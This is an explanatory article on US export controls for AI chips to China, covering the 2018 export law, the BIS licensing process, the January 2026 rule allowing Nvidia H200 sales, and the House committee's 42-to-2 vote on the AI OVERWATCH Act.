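# The AI OVERWATCH Act: the House committee vote of January 2026 on AI chip exports to China

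## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

On January 21, 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review, and in some cases forbid, sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The vote was unusual because the bill's author, Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the committee's Republican chairman, was trying to limit the power of a Republican president, Donald Trump. Trump's political base saw the bill as an attack on his authority, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

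### The chips and their makers

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the Californian company Nvidia introduced in 1999 and which were first sold mainly for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph. GPUs suit both uses because drawing a game scene and running a neural network each require a great deal of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done in parallel.

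AI companies use the chips to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips process vast amounts of data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. A single answer takes far less computing than training does, but inference continues for as long as the model has users. The speed of the links between chips matters a good deal in training, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Inference is often limited by how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Both properties matter for the export rules, because a company can weaken a chip in one respect and leave it strong in another.

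American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its rival AMD, design the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. Khawam (2026), in the Lawfare essay *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes China's difficulty as one of quantity as well as quality: Chinese firms such as Huawei design their own AI chips, but Chinese factories cannot produce as many advanced chips as the country's AI companies want. That shortage gives American export policy most of its force. If China could make enough good chips at home, blocking a sale would reduce Nvidia's revenue but do China little harm.

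### The law behind the controls

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has delegated much of that power to the president in a series of export laws going back to 1940. Those laws used to expire, and presidents repeatedly kept the controls in force by declaring emergencies. According to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the system relied almost entirely on emergency powers for nearly 24 years, from 1994 to 2018.

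The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, ended that arrangement. Congress passed it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy law (the "defence bill"), which Trump signed in August 2018.

The act deals mainly with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. It directs the president to control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. The controls also apply to foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content. A further rule covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, and the Commerce Department has extended this rule to advanced chips. A chip made at a TSMC factory in Taiwan can therefore need US government permission to be shipped to Shanghai.

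Both sides of the dispute can find support in the act's statement of policy, printed in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019). One clause calls for limits on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security. Other clauses require the government to consider the effect on the American economy first, and state that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when buyers can easily get the same goods elsewhere. The act lets the executive branch decide how to balance these concerns.

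### How a licence application works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed export rules and decides whether to grant export licences. It keeps a list of controlled products, each with a classification number and a reason for control. An export licence is the government's permission to send or pass on a controlled product to a named foreign buyer.

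An American company that wants to sell controlled chips to a cloud provider in China applies to BIS. BIS has nine days from registering the application to take a first step, such as granting it, asking for more information or referring it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it. A department that receives the application has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal with reasons, and if it doesn't respond in that time, it is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an operating committee, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, and then to a board of cabinet secretaries. A board member who loses the vote can appeal to the president. Fergusson and colleagues give a 90-day limit for the whole process before it reaches the president, who has no deadline.

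When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant in writing within five days. Under the regulation *Denial of license applications* (2024), the notice must state the legal basis for the refusal and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. Exporting without a required licence is a crime, punishable by up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation.

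Congress has no role in this process. The 2018 act does require the administration to give three congressional committees 30 days' notice before it licenses exports of certain militarily useful goods to countries whose governments have repeatedly supported terrorism. Those countries have included Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but not China.

Much depends on the standard that reviewers apply. Under presumed refusal, which the regulations call a "presumption of denial", reviewers start from no and the applicant has to move them. Under case-by-case review they start from neither answer and judge each application on its facts. The gap is narrower on paper than in practice. BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve an individual application under presumed refusal. Yet some lawyers describe the standard as "effectively barring" exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority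 for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes. (The service is Congress's own research office.)

BIS supplied some evidence for the lawyers' view in January 2026, when it moved licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, which still does not guarantee a licence. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance. Presumed refusal therefore works largely by discouraging companies from applying.

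The executive branch can change export controls quickly. The January rule took effect on January 15, the same day BIS published it. It did not need a vote in Congress, and the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual period of public notice and comment.

### From the first controls to the H200

The current controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, under President Joe Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to export the most powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, along with much of the equipment used to make advanced chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes controls that applied first to chips, then to the tools for making them, and finally to the components of those tools.

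Nvidia then made chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the limits. The A800 and H800 were versions of the two controlled chips, with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS revised its rules so that slower links no longer kept a chip under the limits. The new limits were based on a chip's total processing performance, which combines operations per second with the bit length of each operation, and its performance density, or total processing performance divided by the area of the chip.

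Nvidia then built the H20, a cut-down H100. It had fewer processing cores, which brought its computing power below the new limits, but it kept fast memory and so remained well suited to inference. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the whole series of redesigns. Each time BIS set a numerical limit, Nvidia had a product just below it within about a year, usually much sooner. This was legal, since the thresholds defined exactly what Nvidia could sell.

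The argument over the H20 was already under way when Trump returned to office in January 2025. In April his administration announced that it would ban H20 sales to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Those terms raised a legal question, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. They also broke with the position of earlier administrations that national security controls were not negotiable. According to Khawam, the Trump administration treated the controls as a flexible instrument of trade policy.

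China's government told domestic companies to avoid the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for something better.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government, and that the same approach would apply to AMD and others. *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cautioned that the decision might not lead to any sales, because Beijing had been telling companies to avoid American technology. In April, the same administration had announced a ban on the H20, a far less powerful chip. Congress had voted on neither decision.

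### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress had already tried to set limits by law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, led the GAIN AI Act of 2025, whose full name is the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A Senate amendment to this effect, which the Congressional Research Service summarised, would have had exporters certify that:

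- American buyers had been offered the chips first;
- the sale would not leave American orders waiting;
- the foreign buyer was not getting better terms than American buyers;
- the chips would not help the buyer compete with American companies outside its home market.

Supporters could present the GAIN AI Act as a rule about supply, which made it easier to defend than a ban. Microsoft, a major buyer of AI chips, backed it, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the measure would restrict even chips that posed no threat to national security. The objection has some weight, because a rule that puts American buyers first directly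 addresses only the queue for scarce chips, not the danger from Chinese military use.

Banks and his allies put the GAIN AI Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill. In September 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). They kept it, and the Senate passed the bill in October by 77 votes to 20. The House version, passed on September 10, did not include the act.

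Negotiators from the two chambers then had to settle on one text, and by December 3 they had left out the GAIN AI Act. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a massive lobbying victory in the making for Nvidia. Khawam also links the removal to lobbying by the company and the White House. The lobbyists' task was easier than it might appear from the 77 votes, because senators had voted on an entire defence bill of several thousand pages and the House had never adopted the provision. Opponents only needed the House version to prevail on this point.

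Trump announced the H200 sales five days later. On December 18 he signed the defence bill, which did not include the GAIN AI Act (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Mast announced the AI OVERWATCH Act the next day (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). His bill would give Congress a say over export licences, whereas Banks's GAIN AI Act would have governed who gets to buy chips first.

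### From committee to law

After a member introduces a House bill, the House refers it to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills go no further. The Foreign Affairs Committee is responsible for export controls, and as its chairman, Mast had considerable control over when it considered his own bill.

If the chairman wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members debate the text, vote on changes, and then vote on whether to send the bill to the full House. They can change a few words or adopt a substitute that replaces the entire text. The Foreign Affairs Committee adopted a substitute on January 21, so the bill it approved differs in important ways from the one Mast introduced in December. By approving a bill, a committee recommends it to the House and makes it ready for a vote there, but the approval has no legal force.

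The majority party's leaders decide whether the full House votes on a bill. They can bring it up under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires the support of two thirds of those voting, or under a special rule that allows passage by a simple majority. Axios reported that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had not taken a position on the AI OVERWATCH Act when the committee approved it.

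The Senate must then pass the bill. Its Banking Committee handles export controls, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Senators often introduce a companion bill, their own version, which can move at the same time. Both chambers must approve identical text, which they reach by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing negotiators to a conference committee. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and a veto stands unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override it. The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill unfinished by then lapses.

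Sponsors can avoid several of these stages by attaching their measure to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. They usually choose the defence bill, because Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades and a president can block a single provision only by vetoing the military policy bill for the whole year. But the provision must still survive negotiations between the House and the Senate, where the GAIN AI Act failed.

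## The January 2026 rule allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China

After Trump's announcement of December 8, 2025, Nvidia still needed export licences to sell the H200 to China. The January rule made those licences easier to get, and took effect six days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on Mast's bill. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in the bureau's announcement of the rule that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

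### Which chips and which sales qualify

The January rule makes chips eligible for case-by-case review if their total processing performance is under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The October 2023 limits, which the H20 met, did not consider memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. AMD's chip comes much closer to the ceilings. AMD's specifications list about 2,615 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of about 20,900 (2,615 × 8). The H200's total is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain off limits, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

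According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended regulations contain no such cutoff date. They limit exports of a chip to a share of its American sales, so a chip with no American sales has no export allowance. As the regulations are worded, a new chip designed to fit under the ceilings could qualify once American customers had bought some.

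The easier standard applies only to exports from the United States to users in China, which in US export rules includes Hong Kong and Macau. Re-exports, exports from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of refusal, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, also face that presumption. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring them to the United States before sending them to China if it wants to use the easier standard.

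### What the exporter must certify

An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies a set of certifications, or commits to supplying them before export. Without them, BIS goes back to presumed refusal. The exporter must show that:

- the chip performs as described, with an explanation of any change to its specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory will test every shipment;
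- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US shipments;
- no military, intelligence, weapons-related or blacklisted user will receive the chips or use them remotely;
- the buyer screens its own customers and protects the site where it keeps the chips.

The laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks from each batch. The test confirms only that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

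The supply condition resembles one part of the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had dropped the month before. The condition covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not fill a Chinese order for H200s if that would delay an American order for Blackwells. The promise about factory capacity is harder to judge because that requires knowing what TSMC would have made instead.

Other conditions cover cloud computing, in which a company rents out access to chips it keeps. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are. A cloud provider needs BIS's agreement before it gives an undisclosed user the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on the chips.

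### The 25 percent tariff

In his December announcement, Trump called for a 25 percent payment to the US government, which JD Supra describes as a fee. A fee on exports would have raised the same questions about export taxes and licence fees as the 15 percent arrangement for the H20. The administration instead imposed a tariff on imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff uses the same chip performance thresholds as the January rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

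The tariff and the licensing rule work together. When Nvidia brings a Taiwanese-made H200 into the United States for testing, the government can collect the 25 percent tariff. Nvidia then exports the chip to China with no charge on the export itself.

Khawam describes the tariff as falling on chips ultimately bound for China and notes that critics have questioned its legality. Their objection is probably that the duty works as a tax on exports. The chips enter the United States only because BIS will not readily license them from anywhere else, and they owe the duty because they will leave again. A judge who looked at the duty's purpose could agree, but the administration can reply that customs officers collect it when the chips enter, like any other tariff. The duty is also hard to justify as protection against dangerous imports when the chips are only passing through.

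### What the 50 percent cap allows

The cap applies separately to each chip model. If an exporter has shipped 200,000 of a given chip to customers for use in the United States, it may send at most 100,000 to China and Macau. BIS expresses the cap in units in the introduction to the rule, but in total processing performance, added up over all the chips shipped, in the regulation itself. Both measures give the same limit for a single model because every chip of that model has the same performance rating.

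The count of American sales runs from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application. The cap is therefore cumulative rather than annual, so another 100,000 American sales would allow another 50,000 sales to China. Because the H200 had been on the market since 2024, Nvidia already had a large allowance when the rule took effect.

Khawam estimated the total at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips but did not give the underlying sales figures. Under the formula, an allowance of 900,000 requires American shipments of about 1.8 million H200-equivalents, so the estimate presumably assumed sales of about that size. The actual number of chips could differ, because one MI325X counts as roughly 1.3 H200s by total processing performance.

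The estimate is of a maximum. It assumes that the chipmakers use their whole allowance, that BIS grants the licences and that Beijing lets the chips in. On those assumptions China would receive about twice as many chips as Khawam expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, which implies a domestic output of some 450,000 H200-equivalents. Khawam judged this enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time, or better. A cap set at half of American sales sounds restrictive, but American companies buy so many chips that half of their purchases would have tripled China's new supply for the year. (Whether such sales are wise is a separate argument.)

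### Whether anyone can check the conditions

An exporter can prove some of the certifications with records kept in the United States, such as sales figures and laboratory reports. The rest concern what happens in a Chinese data centre after delivery. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely by whatever methods it saw fit, but the rule does not require inspections in China or any device that reports a chip's location. In practice, much of the evidence about a buyer's conduct comes from the buyer. The exporter relies on the buyer or another party to the sale for the list of remote users, and can also confirm through the buyer that a cloud provider is following the rules.

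Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, made this criticism early in 2026. Khawam quotes their conclusion that the certifications face "significant verification challenges." They argued that a company can redirect chips once they are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military.

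The US Defense Department has identified Tencent, the Chinese internet company, as a "Chinese Military Company." The January rule excludes military end users, as the export regulations define them, and companies on certain blacklists, but it does not mention the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. BIS could therefore license a sale to Tencent without breaking the rule. A large internet company can also serve hundreds of millions of ordinary customers while doing some work for the armed forces, and a certification of what the chips are for does little to separate civilian from military use.

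Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought better drafting would not help because no policy of selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security." He wanted to ban all AI chip exports to China. That position goes well beyond the evidence about verification. One could accept that BIS cannot see inside Chinese data centres and still think that selling a limited number of older chips would do little damage.

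Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions before Congress in February, saying that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licensing terms. His statement addressed the suspicion that the administration would be lenient with Nvidia, but not how BIS would learn that a buyer had broken the terms. The threat of losing future supplies might deter a large Chinese company from breaking them, but only if the company thought it had a fair chance of getting caught.

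### China's pauses and the first deliveries

An H200 also needs the Chinese government's permission to enter China, which for months was harder to get than US permission. After Trump's announcement, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told large technology companies there to pause their orders. By January 13, the day BIS released the text of its rule, David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

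Beijing probably had not rejected the chips outright. Khawam cites AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, who thought Beijing wanted to build up its own industry and get the best available foreign chips in the meantime. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." McGuire called the refusal of imports "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," because Chinese companies were so short of computing power. Beijing also had reasons to hesitate, since buying the chips meant paying a 25 percent charge to a rival government and relying on a supply that government could cut off.

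China then gave some large technology companies conditional approval to buy H200s, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. This let Beijing ease the shortage slightly without taking customers away from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. American licensing terms were also delaying shipments.

By summer, American licences were no longer the main obstacle to sales. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also found that deliveries were negligible even though the number of licensed buyers was growing.

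The first sizeable deliveries of H200s came in August, when Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, received chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was by then issuing import licences case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, they had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

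### What Nvidia earned

H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia's revenue from all its products that quarter was $96.2 billion, so those sales came to less than $1 billion. The company had said that the licences it received in May attracted little interest.

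In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-centre computing products in China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, contrasted this assumption with the H200 shipments that had just begun. Sales of the H200 and related chips in China nevertheless brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Inquisitr.

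The $2.4 billion was about 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about $11 billion, or 9.5 percent, of the company's total revenue, so most of their spending must have gone on something other than H200-class chips sold in China.

Neither Nvidia nor BIS has given a full count of the H200s delivered. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The true number could be lower because the $2.4 billion includes related products.

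### The licence records of November 2026

For most of 2026 the public knew little about what BIS had approved, because the 2018 act normally keeps licence applications confidential. The act allows disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest, and on November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to use that exception. Mast published the records for Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

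The two companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), gave the period covered as December 2025 through May 2026.

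EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed some of the approvals by buyer. One went to a ByteDance subsidiary and another to a Tencent subsidiary, and the table below includes both in the parent companies' totals.

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
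| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| DiDi | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 307,868 | 35.0% |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. McGuire found it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China, and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. His percentage is right for approvals, but the records do not show how many chips China received. Some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, as Inquisitr noted, citing Bloomberg Law. This weakens the charge that BIS ignored the Defense Department, except in the case of Tencent, which Khawam had already described in March as a listed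 company.

Other details in the applications supported the critics. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every one. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called "fake companies" and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. He said it would be of tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS had apparently approved licences with little scrutiny. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in December Meeks was still asking why the administration had not carefully vetted and rejected H200 applications.

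Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion. BIS had approved about one chip in four (879,868 out of 3.4 million, or 26 percent), which to Rasgon suggested a working process rather than automatic approval. But the approval rate is weaker evidence about the security reviews than it seems, because if Khawam's estimate was about right, the cap alone would have stopped the companies from shipping much more than BIS approved.

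EconoTimes listed at least 225,000 AMD chips among the approvals. To export that many MI325Xs under the cap, AMD would need to have shipped 450,000 of them to American customers. A licence can cover more chips than the cap lets a company export, so the approvals do not prove that BIS broke its own rule, but the licensed total is not a reliable count of the chips China was about to receive.

As of May 11, before the August deliveries, BIS had marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped." At the illustrative prices above, the Chinese sales that Nvidia later reported would amount to roughly a tenth of the approved total, not counting AMD's deliveries. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy, a technology research firm, blamed Beijing's import policy for the low sales.

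### Nvidia's withdrawal and the state of the rule

Two days before Mast released the records, Nvidia had given up on the business for the time being. Colette Kress, interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's departure, told investors on November 17 that the company would no longer ship its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. The Chinese business outlet Caixin reported the statement in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

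Nvidia again left China's data-centre computing market out of its forecast, this time for a quarter in which it expected total revenue of $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It had made the same assumption in August and still sold $2.4 billion there, but in November it also announced that it was stopping shipments. A spokesperson said that the earlier deliveries were legal and that Nvidia had stopped despite holding approvals. The committee text of Mast's bill would cancel these licences, among others.

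The January rule was still in force in late November. Its official record lists no corrections, and a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on November 20 that the bureau still based H200 licensing on the rule. A separate BIS rule issued on November 16 dealt with Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. Nvidia could therefore resume shipments under its existing licences, without a new decision by Congress, if it changed its mind and China let the chips in.

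## The committee vote of January 21, 2026

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. OVERWATCH is an acronym for a longer title that refers to overseeing exports and restricting the supply of "weaponizable" technology to high-risk actors. The House referred the bill only to the Foreign Affairs Committee, so Mast did not have to wait for a second chairman to act.

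### The first sponsors and the first text

As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) lists six cosponsors, all Republicans who chaired a relevant committee or subcommittee. John Moolenaar led the House select committee on China, and Rick Crawford led the Intelligence Committee, where Darin LaHood chaired the subcommittee on the National Security Agency and cyber matters. Bill Huizenga, Keith Self and Young Kim each led a regional subcommittee of Foreign Affairs. By the day of the markup, nine more Republicans had cosponsored the bill, but no Democrats had.

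One reason for the Democrats' absence may have been that the introduced text did not permanently forbid the sale of any chip. It had a single class, covered chips, and BIS could license any chip in that class, however powerful, for a country of concern after a temporary freeze. BIS would first have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, with certifications about military use and American supply. Congress could stop the sale only by enacting a joint resolution within that time. The administration could therefore have allowed Blackwell sales to China over the objections of a majority in both chambers if Trump vetoed the resolution and either chamber fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

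### The hearing of January 14

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" on January 14, the day before the January rule took effect. Mast argued for his bill in his opening statement, which the committee published as *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). As chairman, he already reviewed proposed sales of fighter jets, their engines and their missiles, and he wanted Congress to have the same say over chips that could strengthen a foreign military.

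"Not every chip sale is a military sale," Mast conceded. "Many of them are." He argued that private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also work for the Chinese military, so selling chips to them may help it. The comparison with arms sales is weaker for a buyer like the ride-hailing company DiDi, for which BIS later approved as many chips as for Alibaba. Mast's bill would require the same notice to Congress for sales to either company.

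At the hearing, Mast credited Trump's first-term limits on chipmaking tools with widening the American lead, and he quoted the Defense Department's new AI strategy in support of closer oversight. He did not attack Trump. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute whose advocacy arm supported the bill, was blunter about current policy. FDD's written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), offered to dispel "myths" that were leading policymakers "toward a losing path."

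The committee's senior Democrats had already gone further. On January 12, Gregory Meeks and Gabe Amo of Rhode Island wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to challenge the decision to sell advanced chips to China, according to *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026). In December, Meeks had also introduced his own bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. Mast's committee had not yet marked it up.

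### What the substitute changed

The markup began at 10 a.m. on January 21. Hill Heat's *Markup of H.R. 4368, to authorize the Caribbean Basin Security Initiative* (2026) lists Mast's bill as one of twelve measures on the agenda, which also included a resolution for the Dalai Lama's 90th birthday and a bill about the State Department's art purchases. The notice also shows that a substitute version of Mast's bill was planned.

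The committee adopted Mast's substitute without objection. Comparing the introduced text with Khawam's account of the committee text shows these main changes:

- BIS would have to refuse every licence for a new class, restricted chips, which includes Nvidia's best Blackwell chips.
- The same refusal would apply to many less powerful chips if companies first marketed them after January 1, 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing another H20 to fit just under the limit.
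- The secretary of state could add other countries under US arms embargoes to the countries of concern, and Venezuela, which the introduced text had named, was no longer on the fixed list.
- Congress would get 60 days' notice of a licence during its summer recess, instead of 30.
- A strategy that the administration had to send to Congress grew from a national security study into a government-wide plan for staying ahead of China, the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy."
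- BIS would have to wait 24 months after submitting that strategy, instead of 18, before it could change the bill's technical thresholds, and would then need to consult Congress and find that the change did no harm to national security.

Most of these changes made the bill stricter, but the power to add countries gave the executive branch some discretion. According to Axios, Mast said the administration had given "technical assistance" with it, meaning advice on how a bill would work. Agencies often give such advice on bills they oppose, so it is weak evidence that the White House had come to support the bill. David Sacks still publicly opposed it.

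### Whether the new provision is a two-year ban

Axios reported that the bill now included a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China. *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), a press extract on the website of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, also gives the period as two years. *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, gave it as "at least two years," as did Meeks during the markup.

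The ban on restricted chips would last at least 24 months, and calling it a 24-month ban is misleading. According to Khawam, the committee text requires BIS to refuse all licences for these chips, with no exceptions or waivers. The thresholds that determine which chips are restricted are fixed for 24 months. After that, BIS can change them, but the ban continues unless BIS does so or Congress passes another law.

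The wording is easiest to see in a later version, the amendment that Mast offered to the defence bill in June 2026. On these points, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) matches Khawam's description of the committee text. It requires BIS to "deny all licenses" for restricted chips, with no end date. The 24 months run from the day the administration submits its strategy, for which the amendment sets no deadline. If the bill had become law on March 1, 2026, and the administration had taken six months to submit the strategy, BIS could not have raised the thresholds before September 2028.

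BIS would have to refuse licences for all covered chips until 14 days after Congress received the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have a reason to finish it sooner. Even so, the earliest possible change would come late in Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

The provision would have made little immediate difference to Nvidia's Blackwell sales. BIS already reviewed license applications for those chips with a presumption of denial, and Bloomberg accurately described the new ban as putting existing controls into law. But under the committee text, BIS could not have relaxed its Blackwell policy by issuing a rule, as it had just done for the H200.

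### Why Democrats supported it

Meeks praised Mast's work on a compromise and singled out the new class of restricted chips as a welcome addition. Once the bill was law, this class would block Blackwell sales without Democrats having to win a vote or override a veto, as they would under congressional review.

The bill did not ban the H200, the chip the administration had agreed to sell. Meeks told the committee he wished the bill "directly prohibited the sale of H200s," but said it would delay those sales and let Congress review them. That was a fair description, because the committee text would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones for a time, after which BIS could approve H200s again if it gave notice.

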